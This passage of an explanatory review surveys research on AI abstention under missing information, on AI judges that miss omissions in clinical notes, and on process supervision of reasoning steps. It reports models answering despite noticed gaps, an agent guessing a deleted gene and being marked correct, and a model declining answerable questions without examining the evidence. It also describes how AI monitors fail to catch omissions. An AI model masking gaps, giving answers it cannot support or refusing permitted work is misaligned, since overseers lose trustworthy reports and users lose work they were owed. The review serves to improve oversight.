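In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models of 4 to 32 billion parameters with ordinary versions of the same models. Even though the prompt warned that information might be missing, the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary versions were on average better at abstaining. The reasoning models typically identified what was missing within the first quarter of their reasoning.

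The same study included 83 people, who recognised unanswerable questions more reliably than the reasoning models did. But the people had an easier task, because they saw examples first and then chose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable", while the models wrote free answers. When people did answer an unanswerable question, they often did so because they had made a specific assumption. Asked who the prime minister is, for instance, someone might name their own country's.

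### Declining when the evidence is enough

A model can also make the opposite error, abstaining when the missing information could not change the answer. The clinical scores that Watanabe and colleagues used can expose this error, because a total may be certain to reach the threshold even with an item missing. The Apgar score, for example, rates a newborn baby on five signs worth up to two points each, and a total of 7 or more is normal. One case omitted the baby's muscle tone but described the other four signs, which came to 7 points. The missing item could only raise the total, so the score was certain to be normal. GPT-5.2 scored the four signs correctly but did not add them up, and replied that it could not determine the result because one component was missing.

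This error was less common than answering too soon. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2 was right in 21 of 26 cases where the incomplete information was enough to settle the answer, but in only 16 of 28 where it was not. The corresponding figures were 28 of 28 and 18 of 30 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 29 of 29 and 15 of 30 for Gemini 3 Pro. In one of its errors, Gemini listed four blood tests missing from a pancreatitis score, any three of which could have made the case severe. It then concluded that the case was not severe because the available results were normal.

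Watanabe and colleagues also tried a prompt that urged the models to answer only when very sure. With this prompt, Llama 4 Maverick recognised 19 of 22 undeterminable cases, up from 16, but its score on the determinable ones fell from 17 of 21 to 13. Across all models and prompts, higher scores on one kind of case tended to go with lower scores on the other (a correlation of −0.45). Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the models were adjusting their general readiness to abstain rather than working out whether each case was determinable, and that fewer premature answers inevitably mean more needless abstentions.

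"Inevitably" is too strong, even on the paper's own figures. With the cautious prompt, Gemini 3 Pro recognised 20 undeterminable cases instead of 15 and still got every determinable one right. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised five more undeterminable cases but got two fewer determinable ones right. The samples are small, but the stronger models seem to have lost fewer correct answers on determinable cases when prompted to be cautious.

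### Newer models

By late 2026, several models had become very good at recognising missing evidence, at least when the answer format let them report it. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests AI agents on investigating land change with satellite images and maps, and they can answer "insufficient evidence" to any question. Ten models gave that answer in at least 30 of the 36 runs where it was correct. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 35 and GPT-6 Astra in all 36, but Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 5.

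GPT-6 Astra also declined to answer in 38.8% of runs on answerable questions that required recognising something in the imagery. It usually stopped after about two tool calls, mostly without opening an image. It declined 25 of these questions on all three attempts even though the evidence was available, and Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time.

Other tests from the same period show less progress. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research, with an option to abstain. When the correct answer was among the choices, abstention rates ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only about five percentage points on average. The replacement changed the choices but not the evidence, and the models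 did not have the papers the questions came from. Some of ChatGPT Astra's abstentions may therefore have accurately signalled that it lacked the information to answer.

Some models also still notice that information is missing and answer anyway. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, asked agents which gene identifies a type of blood-vessel cell in a dataset, after deleting that gene from the data. One agent noted that the gene, PECAM1, was absent but chose it as "the only option left". The answer was true and the benchmark marked it correct, but anyone who took it for a finding from the dataset would be mistaken. On 18 questions of this kind, agents running Claude models were 95% accurate with the data and 83% accurate without any data.

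### What an overseer can infer

A definite answer is weak evidence that the model had what it needed. Suppose one in five of the hospital's records lacks a test on which the dose depends, and the AI behaves like the unmodified Qwen3 in Gu and colleagues' experiment. It answers every question with complete information and 78.9% of those without. If it recommends a dose, the chance that a test is missing falls from 20% only to about 16%:

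(0.2 × 0.789) / (0.2 × 0.789 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.16

With the rates that Qwen3 showed after training, the chance would fall to about 7%.

A model's stated confidence may help a little to show when information is missing. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) gave models clinical questions whose only correct option was "insufficient information". GPT-5 chose that option in 19.2% of cases, half as often as the older GPT-4o. But it gave a wrong answer with high confidence in only 18.6% of cases, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o.

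How reliably an abstention signals missing evidence depends heavily on the model. In *EarthRecord*, Opus 5.5 answered "insufficient evidence" about 44 times, and 35 of those answers were correct. GPT-6 Astra did so about 124 times, and only 36 were correct, though it never missed a real gap. An overseer who did not know how often each model abstains on answerable questions could not tell that Opus 5.5's abstentions deserve much more trust. The share of correct abstentions also depends on how common real gaps are, and only about 5% of runs in this test had one.

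An abstention is more useful if the model names what is missing, because the overseer can then check whether the missing information matters. GPT-5.2 was wrong to abstain on the newborn's score, but it reported that muscle tone was missing. A doctor who read that could try the lowest and highest possible values for muscle tone, get totals of 7 and 9, and record the score as normal without examining the baby again.

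## Why AI judges overlook what is absent

When an AI doesn't report that information is missing, the overseer has to notice the gap. AI judges are much worse at this than at noticing false statements. Suppose an AI writes up a consultation for a patient's record. If it writes that the patient's kidneys filter 42 ml a minute when the doctor said 24 (an error of commission), a judge with the transcript can compare the two numbers. If it leaves out the kidney test (an error of omission), the note contains no sentence about it for the judge to check. When a judge misses an omission, the next doctor or AI to read the record will lack evidence without knowing it.

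### Finding deleted lines

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a very simple version of this task. They gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, then asked which lines were missing. If the original ran 117, 121, 125, 129 and the copy ran 117, 125, 129, the answer was 121. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed code changes. A short program could have solved every problem by comparing the two versions.

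The score, called F1, combines the share of deleted lines that a model listed with the share of its listed lines that were missing. Among 14 models available in early 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average at 71.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 69.6%. GPT-4o averaged 42.0%. The top two models both scored over 95% on the number sequences, but no model scored above 40% on the code. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a problem for an overseer looking for a single omission.

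Added lines were much easier to find than deleted ones. Three models scored about 99.5% on poems with inserted text from *Harry Potter*, compared with between 30% and 74% on poems with deleted lines. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, since a line about Harry Potter looks out of place in a poem even to a reader who has never seen the original.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from attention, the mechanism that language models use to draw on earlier text. At each point, the model compares a list of numbers called a query, q, with a similar list called a key, k, for each token it has read. The weight it gives to token i is:

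weight of i = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of the lists, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the tokens the model has read. A deleted line has no tokens in the copy, so it has no keys there and receives no weight. The model can still attend to the line in the original, but it must work out that nothing in the copy matches.

To test this explanation, the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Average scores rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. A row of underscores also helped, though less. These results fit the explanation but don't establish it, because a marker also shows the model where to look. An overseer can't use this remedy, because she would need to know where the gap was to mark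 it.

### Omissions in clinical notes

Real omissions are harder to find than deleted lines. A clinical note paraphrases and condenses a conversation, so most of the words in the transcript are missing from even a perfect note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* measures how well AI judges find omissions in clinical notes drafted by AI.

To test a judge, the researchers needed notes that they knew were missing a particular fact. They could not assume that doctors' own notes were complete, because an AI auditor compared 98 of them with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every one. The researchers therefore had an AI list the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and three AI critics checked the list. An AI then used the list to correct the doctor's note. The researchers used each corrected note as the clean version and made copies of it that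 each contained a single error.

The result was 500 pairs of notes. In 298 pairs, the flawed copy omitted a fact, and in the other 202 it contained an added or altered statement. Removing a fact completely was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and only 71 of 126 attempts at complete removal passed the checks. Some omission pairs therefore keep a trace of the fact elsewhere in the note by design.

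The researchers built eight judges from one GPT model by varying three choices. The judge checked either accuracy alone or accuracy and completeness, answered with either a yes-or-no verdict or a score out of ten, and judged each note either once or eight times. Their main measure was how often a judge rated the flawed copy below the clean one, with ties counting as half:

paired discrimination = P(flawed rated lower) + ½ × P(tie)

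The eight judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Two of the judge designs showed a similar gap when the researchers replaced the GPT model with a Gemini model. Human reviewers may not share this weakness, since physicians in an earlier study caught omissions about as often as other errors.

Part of the gap could come from how the researchers made the errors. They made all 202 additions and alterations in an earlier round, and most of the omissions in a later round that used a different procedure. Counting only the later omissions slightly widened the best judge's gap, from 0.305 to 0.329. The later round had no additions or alterations to compare, but the same judge also scored 0.827 on a separate collection of errors that physicians had labelled. The researchers had no comparable outside collection of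 omissions.

### Changes that only moved the threshold

An AI judge in a hospital normally sees one note, with no clean copy to compare it with. It can catch more omissions just by flagging more notes, whether or not they have omissions. Its detection rate (the share of notes with omissions that it flags) therefore means little without its false-alarm rate (the share of clean notes that it flags).

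Most of the obvious remedies changed how readily the judges flagged notes without making them much better at telling notes with omissions from clean ones. A judge that checked completeness and gave eight yes-or-no verdicts flagged 42.3% of notes with omissions and 32.1% of clean ones. Asking for scores instead cut those rates to 8.3% and 6.5%. On physician-labelled errors, telling the judge to check completeness also raised both its detection rate, from 87.8% to 96.8%, and its false-alarm rate, from 52.8% to 72.9%, but the judge separated good texts from bad ones no better than before.

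Changing the judge's instructions worked slightly better. The researchers' own commercial judge had been told that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line lowered its detection rate from 16.4% to 13.1%, while replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the rate to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate stayed at 12.1% throughout, so the improvement was real, but paired discrimination was still only 0.556.

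The researchers also used an automatic optimiser, which repeatedly rewrote a judge's prompt and kept the versions that scored better. For the strongest of the eight judges, the optimiser's best prompt improved paired discrimination by only 0.004 on notes the optimiser had not seen, far less than the variation between identical runs.

None of these judges were allowed to reason before answering. When the researchers let one do so, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.670 on a smaller set of notes. It also improved on added and altered content, so the gap between those and omissions remained.

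### Listing the facts first

The remedy that helped most replaces the question "Is anything missing?" with many smaller questions that the judge can look up. The researchers' pipeline has four steps:

1. An AI reads the transcript without the note and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second check removes unsupported and duplicate facts, then grades the rest by importance.
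3. A judge looks for each fact in the note and marks it as present, partly present or absent.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

For instance, if the patient is allergic to the antibiotic clindamycin, the judge has to answer whether the note records that allergy, so it has a specific statement to look for.

The researchers also tested a single prompt that tells a judge to list the facts and check each one before scoring the note. The optimiser had produced this prompt in an earlier search, but it had worked poorly because the judge had no room to reason through the steps. When given that room, the judge scored most clean notes ten out of ten, so the researchers flagged any note that scored below ten in at least two of three runs.

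| Judge | Paired: omissions | Paired: added or altered | Detection rate for omissions | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness, eight yes-or-no verdicts | 0.591 | 0.869 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Completeness, eight scores | 0.634 | 0.939 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Fact-listing pipeline | 0.795 | 0.661 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Fact-listing prompt | 0.670 | 0.978 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even at the better detection rate, the judge missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with omissions. The pipeline caught fewer of them, but it identifies the missing fact, so a doctor can check it directly. The single prompt returns only a score, but it costs about a tenth as much per note.

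The list explains only part of the pipeline's advantage. On the smaller set of notes, giving an ordinary judge the list but still asking for one overall score raised its paired discrimination from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline, which judged each fact separately, reached 0.786. The way the system combines those verdicts also matters. One missing fact among 38 lowers the share of facts present by less than three percentage points, a drop that other small differences between notes can hide. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on that share caught 7.6% of notes with omissions, while flagging every note judged to lack a critical fact caught 20.6%.

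There is weaker evidence that the single prompt succeeded because it listed facts. An ordinary prompt with the same room to reason matched it on paired discrimination, at 0.670 against 0.669. The researchers didn't test whether that prompt could also have produced a useful rule for flagging notes.

The test may also be circular, because the researchers made it by listing facts from transcripts, as the pipeline does. However, a separate fact-listing method with its own prompts did about as well on paired discrimination. A physician also blindly reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and an ordinary judge disagreed, and agreed with the pipeline's verdict every time, though this physician was one of the researchers. The researchers designed the pipeline themselves and did the study at Composo, a company that develops evaluation tools commercially. They have released the test notes and prompts,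 so others can check the results.

Performance changed considerably on 261 notes from commercial products. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those that an AI panel had cleared. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. The panel may have missed omissions in some of the notes it cleared, so the true false-alarm rates could be lower. With stricter thresholds, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 5.2% of the cleared notes. A hospital would therefore have to set the threshold using its own notes.

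The pipeline was also worse than all eight ordinary judges at detecting added or altered content. An invented examination doesn't remove any of the listed facts, so it is unlikely to lower the note's score. A hospital using the pipeline would need another judge to check that the note's statements are true.

### A fact that survives elsewhere

Both fact-listing methods failed almost completely when a fact was missing from one section of the note but appeared in another. For example, the examination section might omit a finding that the doctor's concluding impression mentions. Of the 57 notes of this kind, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four, which is about the rate at which each flagged clean notes.

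In 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full collection, the surviving mention of the fact was under a different heading, where a doctor reading only the relevant section would miss it. The pipeline checks whether the note contains the fact, so the judges were arguably right to answer yes. The researchers suggest checking each section separately, which would turn the problem into one of finding misplaced facts, but they have not tested this.

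### Judges that fill the gap themselves

A judge can also miss an omission because it supplies the missing piece from its own knowledge or from elsewhere in the problem. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, give an example from a set of logic puzzles. Models had to prove a conclusion from numbered facts and rules, citing what they used at each step. Two models reached the same conclusion as follows, where each name stands for a statement in the puzzle:

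| Line | Qwen3-235B (thinking version) | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Operational | Operational |
| Premise | Dispensers | Dispensers |
| Rule 5: if Operational and Dispensers, then Controlled | Cited | Not cited |
| Conclusion | Controlled | Controlled |
| Verdict of the formal prover | Valid | Invalid |
| Verdict of the AI judges | Valid | Valid |

Given only the two premises, Operational and Dispensers could be true while Controlled is false. Rule 5 excludes this case, so the conclusion follows only if the proof includes Rule 5. Prover9, a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from stated premises, rejected QwQ's step. The AI judges accepted it, probably because the conclusion was plausible and they filled in the missing rule themselves.

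QwQ may have used Rule 5 without citing it, since the puzzle did include the rule. But a judge who fills in a missing rule can overlook a mistake. Suppose the hospital's AI writes that the patient's kidneys filter 24 ml a minute, so the dose is 250 mg. A pharmacist who knows that the threshold is 30 ml will fill in the threshold herself and approve the reasoning. But an AI that wrongly recalled the threshold as 25 ml would write the same sentence, and later give too much of the drug to a patient whose kidneys filter 27 ml. To find the error, the pharmacist would have to ask the AI which rule it used.

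This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often judges fill gaps. Across a larger sample, three AI judges agreed with human experts on 71.5% to 83.9% of proofs, even with reference solutions to consult. Wu and colleagues reached 95.2% agreement by having an AI translate each step into formal logic for Prover9 to check. The judges also rejected some valid steps that combined several inferences, so not all of their mistakes came from filling gaps. The human experts were co-authors of the paper.

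Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, found the same pattern in models judging definitions. They took definitions from an international standard and either deleted a phrase or swapped some of the words. One definition describes standby redundancy as keeping spare elements inactive until a failure occurs in a primary element. The researchers deleted "in a primary element", which leaves open what has to fail. GPT-5.2 accepted the shortened definition, but its explanation put the primary element back in.

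Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 83.2% of definitions with swapped words but only 48.4% of those with a deleted phrase. In a sample of its mistaken acceptances, it had often identified the problem but accepted the definition as good enough. GPT-5.2 with reasoning rejected 93.9% of the shortened definitions, but it also rejected 66.8% of the correct ones, compared with 25.4% for Opus 4.6. Much of GPT-5.2's apparent skill at finding omissions was therefore a general tendency to reject definitions. Some deletions were minor enough that a careful human might have accepted the result.

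### When the overseer lacks the source

Listing facts can reveal an omission only if the overseer has the source that contained the missing fact. A judge with the consultation transcript can list the kidney test and find that the note leaves it out. If the judge has only the note, or if nobody mentioned the test during the consultation, the test won't be on the list and the note can pass every check. Similarly, the models in Ejaz and colleagues' experiment saw the shortened definitions but not the standard, so they had to rely on memory to tell whether a phrase was missing.

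An overseer without the source can still list what the decision requires. Because the dosing rule depends on kidney function, a pharmacist who knows the rule can look for a kidney test even if nothing in the record mentions one. She can find information this way that never reached the record, but not a fact she had no reason to expect, such as a remark by the patient about a past reaction to the drug.

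## Process supervision: valid steps from wrong or missing premises

Under process supervision, an overseer grades every step of the AI's reasoning, so in principle she could tell a bad inference from a valid inference from a wrong premise. But the step labels that developers normally use do not record this difference, and a missing premise is hard to notice.

### How developers label steps

The best-known step labels come from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had people grade a model's solutions to competition mathematics problems, one step at a time. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels, each +1 for a step that is correct and advances the solution, 0 for a neutral step or −1 for an incorrect one. A process reward model trained on these labels was better at picking out correct solutions than a model trained only on final answers.

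Human labels are expensive, so developers also derive step labels from final answers. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, describe two common ways to do this. One gives every step an equal share of the credit or blame. The other runs the model several times from each step and scores the step by how often those runs reach the right answer.

Neither method measures whether the step is correct. Suppose the hospital's AI has no kidney test and assumes healthy kidneys. Most continuations will then end in 500 mg, so even a step with a correct calculation will get a low score.

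Developers use step scores as a reward in training and to choose between several solutions to the same problem. To choose, they often multiply each solution's step scores together, so one very low score is enough to rule that solution out.

### What the first-error rule merges

The usual rule is to find the first error and treat everything after it as wrong. In Jia and colleagues' version, a step is wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before, and later steps inherit the error. Let eₜ be 1 if the first t steps contain an error and 0 if they do not. Then

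e₁ ≤ e₂ ≤ … ≤ eₙ

A solution that goes wrong at step 3 is still wrong at step 4, however good step 4 is.

This rule is sensible because once a solution contains a wrong number, it is unclear whether an accurate calculation that uses that number should count as correct. Someone who only wants to reject bad solutions doesn't need to decide.

The words "false or does not follow" put two different failures under one label, and someone looking for the cause of an error needs to tell them apart. If the hospital's AI recalls the dosing threshold as 20 ml instead of 30, that step is false. If it recalls the threshold correctly but halves the dose above 30 ml, its conclusion does not follow. Both steps get the same mark, and so does every later step, whether or not it adds a new mistake.

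Jia and colleagues train their own model only on whether each final answer was right. They assume that a wrong answer contains at least one wrong step and a right answer contains none. This is a reasonable approximation in mathematics, where the question normally supplies everything the solver needs. In a hospital, an answer can be wrong only because the record included another patient's test, and training would still push the model to mark one of the steps as wrong. Training would also push it to mark bad steps as good when the answer was right by luck.

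### Checking each step against its premises

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, separate a step's own mistakes from those it inherits. They define a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps from which a checker can verify it. If the checker loses any one of them, it can no longer do so. Their method has three stages:

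1. A language model reads the question and the solution so far, then lists the premises of each step.
2. A language model checks each step for mathematical errors on its own, and then checks whether it follows from its premises. It does not see the rest of the solution.
3. A program follows the links between steps and marks any step that passed both checks but depends on a wrong one.

A native error is a mistake in the step itself, such as a miscalculation. An accumulation error is a valid step with at least one wrong premise.

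For example, suppose a clinic has four boxes of 30 tablets and 20 loose tablets. Five patients each take two tablets a day, and the next delivery comes in 14 days. An AI works out whether the tablets will last:

| Step | Premises | First-error rule | Premise check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The boxes hold 4 × 30 = 110 tablets | None | Wrong | Native error |
| 2. The clinic has 110 + 20 = 130 tablets | Step 1 | Wrong | Accumulation error |
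| 3. The patients take 5 × 2 = 10 tablets a day | None | Wrong | Correct |
| 4. The tablets will last 130 ÷ 10 = 13 days | Steps 2 and 3 | Wrong | Accumulation error |
| 5. They will run out a day before the delivery | Step 4 | Wrong | Accumulation error |

The boxes actually hold 120 tablets, so the clinic has 140, exactly enough for 14 days. The first-error rule marks all five steps as wrong, including step 3, which is true and does not depend on step 1. The premise check identifies one multiplication error and three steps affected by it.

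Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on a small Llama model's solutions to problems from four mathematics collections. They also had GPT-4o insert errors into some of the correct solutions. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels. Two of the researchers inspected 71 samples and found problems with the premise labels in four and the error labels in five.

Checking steps against their premises generally worked better than showing the model the whole solution. GPT-4o's accuracy at classifying steps rose from 67–69% to 73–80% across the four collections, and Qwen2.5-72B's rose by 10 to 17 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller models, improved on three collections but lost five points on the fourth.

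The largest gains were on accumulation errors. These are the shares of steps that two models classified correctly in naturally wrong solutions to school problems:

| Model and what it saw | Correct steps | Native errors | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole solution | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, whole solution | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
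| Llama-3.1-70B, premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |

Much of the improvement in the last column probably comes from the program, which identifies inherited errors from the links so that the model no longer has to recognise them. But if the model misses the slip in step 1 of the clinic example, the program will pass all the steps that depend on it. A missing link has a similar effect, although GPT-4o found 90% to 94% of the premises.

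The labels also show only one fault in some steps that have two. If step 4 had read 130 ÷ 10 = 15, it would have had both a wrong premise and a miscalculation, but the method would have labeled it only a native error. Correcting the division would still leave the answer wrong, at 13 days instead of 14.

Showing the model less of the solution also caused more false alarms. GPT-4o's accuracy on correct solutions to competition problems fell from 98.6% to 91.8%, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on correct solutions to school problems fell from 91.9% to 65.4%.

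### Premises that appear nowhere

Premise links connect steps in the solution. If a solution never states a condition it needs, no link can point to that condition, and the checker has to detect the gap without one.

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, measured this skill, which they call prerequisite sensitivity, alongside other kinds of error detection. They had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to include particular types of error. A prerequisite error might be dividing both sides of x² = 3x by x to get x = 3. The division is valid only if x is not zero, so it misses the solution x = 0.

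The score is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct steps:

PRMScore = ½ × F1(wrong steps) + ½ × F1(correct steps)

A model that calls every step correct therefore scores badly, and random guessing gets about 50. The table compares people with the averages for 14 openly available process reward models and four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, o1-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0):

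| Type of error | People | Process reward models | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | 81.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| Redundant step | 80.2 | 50.5 | 64.6 |
| Circular reasoning | 81.7 | 52.9 | 62.0 |
| False statement | 84.8 | 61.5 | 72.4 |
| Contradiction between steps | 85.0 | 58.1 | 68.6 |
| Rule that does not apply here | 81.3 | 56.3 | 70.4 |
| Overconfident false claim | 86.1 | 64.2 | 70.7 |
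| Subtly altered statement | 82.1 | 59.5 | 65.6 |

The general-purpose models did worst on missing conditions, though only slightly worse than on circular reasoning. For the process reward models, only redundant and circular steps were harder to detect than missing conditions, and those steps waste effort but need not make a solution wrong. People found missing conditions only a little harder than most other errors. The human scores come from three volunteers and 450 examples, so small differences between scores mean little. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

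Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, built a similar test from 6,500 medical questions, with 14 types of error and physician-reviewed labels. They created prerequisite errors by deleting a step that a later one needed. In the hospital example, this would mean removing the kidney function check but keeping the step that names the dose. The error label then has to go on one of the remaining steps.

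Zheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on separate examples of the same kind, starting from Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters. It found 75.7% of all wrong steps, but the rate varied greatly by type:

| Type of error | Share of wrong steps found |
|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | 53.4% |
| False medical fact | 67.2% |
| Missing safety check | 68.8% |
| Invented finding | 86.4% |
| Altered number | 97.5% |

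One solution, for example, included an invented result for AFP, a protein that doctors measure when they suspect certain tumours. Later steps relied on this result, yet the solution still reached the right diagnosis, an immature teratoma. A checker with the case description can see that it contains no AFP result.

As with clinical notes, missing material was often harder to detect than invented material. But false medical facts were about as hard to find as missing safety checks, so errors can be hard to detect even when nothing is missing. The checker needs medical knowledge to reject a false fact that the question does not mention.

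Zheng and colleagues compared two training sets of equal size, only one of which had examples of missing prerequisites. Including these examples raised the detection rate for this error by 7.4 percentage points, but it also raised the share of correct solutions falsely flagged as containing an error by 1.3 points.

It is less clear how well the strongest general-purpose models detect missing prerequisites. GPT-5.4 had the best overall PRMScore of those tested, at 75.4, and scored 75.8 on solutions that included a missing prerequisite. Many of those solutions also contained other errors, so the 75.8 does not measure how often the model noticed the missing prerequisite.

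Both benchmarks use errors inserted by language models, and naturally occurring errors may be harder to find. On Mukherjee and colleagues' school problems, GPT-4o classified 86.7% of steps correctly when the errors were inserted but only 65.2% when they occurred naturally. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word frequencies and showed it one step at a time, without the question or the rest of the solution. It still scored 67.6 on a matched set of steps, so some of the errors could be detected from wording alone.

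### False and incomplete premises in legal arguments

An AI can reason from a wrong premise even when its evidence is correct. In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 175 multiple-choice questions about American civil procedure, each supplied with the legal rules needed to answer it. The researchers classified the flawed answers mainly by whether the conclusion was right and whether its premises were false or incomplete.

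One question concerns Marla, who has moved to Denver for a two-year course and may or may not stay afterwards. In law, her home is the place where she lives and intends to remain indefinitely, and having no definite plan to leave counts as intending to remain. Many models concluded from the length of the course that her home was still in Montana. They had the right rule and facts but misinterpreted the rule.

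About 96% of the arguments that reached a conclusion from false premises contained a misinterpretation of the question or the material supplied with it. When that material is enough to settle the question, such an error is faulty reasoning, even though it appears as a false premise. An overseer can find it by comparing the premise with the question and the material.

Mishra and colleagues classify a wrong conclusion from correct premises as "incomplete premises". They argue that either something was missing from the premises or the model failed to write down a key one. They therefore have no separate category for a wrong conclusion from premises that are both correct and complete. They also found that automatic evaluators struggled to judge whether an argument's premises were sufficient.

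This scheme merges causes of error that an overseer may need to separate. Suppose the hospital's AI writes that the patient's kidneys filter 24 ml, that the dose should be halved below 30 ml, and that the patient therefore needs the full 500 mg. The premises are complete, but the conclusion contradicts them. The scheme would give this error the same label as a dose that the AI named without any kidney test.

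The study does show that correct answers often rest on flawed premises. GPT-4o chose the right option for 73.7% of the questions, but only 44.5% of its answers were both right and free of flawed premises. These figures depend on an automatic evaluator, also GPT-4o, and some of its decisions are debatable. In Marla's case, it marked a premise as false for calling her intentions ambiguous, although Mishra and colleagues describe her plans that way. The evaluator did find about 87% of the errors that people had identified in a sample of answers from the other four models.

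### One corrupted step or many missing steps

*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested whether judges can find a bad inference and whether they can notice missing steps, using the same 450 solutions for both. The solutions came from PRM800K and had a median length of 13 steps, and people had marked every step +1.

For the first test, a language model rewrote one step in the middle of each solution so that it sounded plausible but no longer followed. It might change "add 19x" to "subtract 19x", for example. The judges saw either the rewritten step with the steps before it, or the whole solution. Mittal and Arike also ran both versions with the original step in place to count false alarms:

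| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step: corrupted step rejected | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Single step: original step rejected | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Whole solution: error reported | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Whole solution: corrupted step identified | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Perfect solution: error reported | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

When the judges saw whole solutions, they reported an error in about nine out of ten corrupted ones, but also in roughly half of the perfect ones. Much of their high detection rate therefore comes from a general tendency to report errors. They identified the corrupted step much less often, and on average the step they named came too early. When they reported an error, they were within two steps of the corrupted one 76% to 81% of the time, which could still help a person decide where to look.

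Some of the false alarms may have been reasonable. The published prompts for these tests include the solution's steps but apparently not the question. A step that uses a number from the question does not follow from the earlier steps alone, so a strict judge could fairly reject it.

The judge o4-mini was better at catching corrupted steps that contained many mathematical symbols than those written mostly in words. When it wrongly accepted a step, it tended to affirm in its explanation that the step followed instead of checking it. This is a concern for medicine and law, where most arguments are in words.

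For the second test, Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps at random. The judges then scored how much of the necessary reasoning was present, from 0 for none to 4 for all of it. The reference scores came from GPT-4.1, which for this purpose also saw the original solution and a list of the deleted steps. These are the average scores:

| Middle steps deleted | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini | Reference |
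|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| 30% | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 | 3.06 |
| 50% | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 | 2.44 |
| 70% | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 | 2.17 |

Even with 70% of the middle steps deleted, the judges' average scores stayed near 3, which means "most, but not all" of the relevant steps were present. These scores are partly reasonable, because deleting 70% of the middle section of a 13-step solution (steps 4 to 11) removes six steps and leaves seven, which is still more than half. But the judges were also poor at telling which solutions had lost more. At this level of deletion, the correlation between their scores and the reference scores was at most 0.33, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

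GPT-4.1 was both a judge and the source of the reference scores, which could have favoured it. There is no obvious sign of this, since o4-mini's average was closer to the reference than GPT-4.1's at every level. But no person checked the reference scores, so they don't show exactly how generous the judges were.

In its two roles, GPT-4.1 scored the same shortened solutions with the same scoring guide. It gave an average of 2.95 when it saw only the remaining steps and 2.17 when it also saw the removed ones. Part of this gap may come from being told that steps had been removed. Still, the gap suggests that the judge's main problem was a lack of evidence about what the solution should have contained.

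### Premises from outside the solution

A checker that reviews each step can tell a new mistake from an inherited one if it finds the original mistake and identifies how the steps depend on each other. If the checker also has the AI's source material, it can tell a premise that misstates the source from one that repeats it accurately. The checker still can't establish that the source is true, because checking an inference shows only whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

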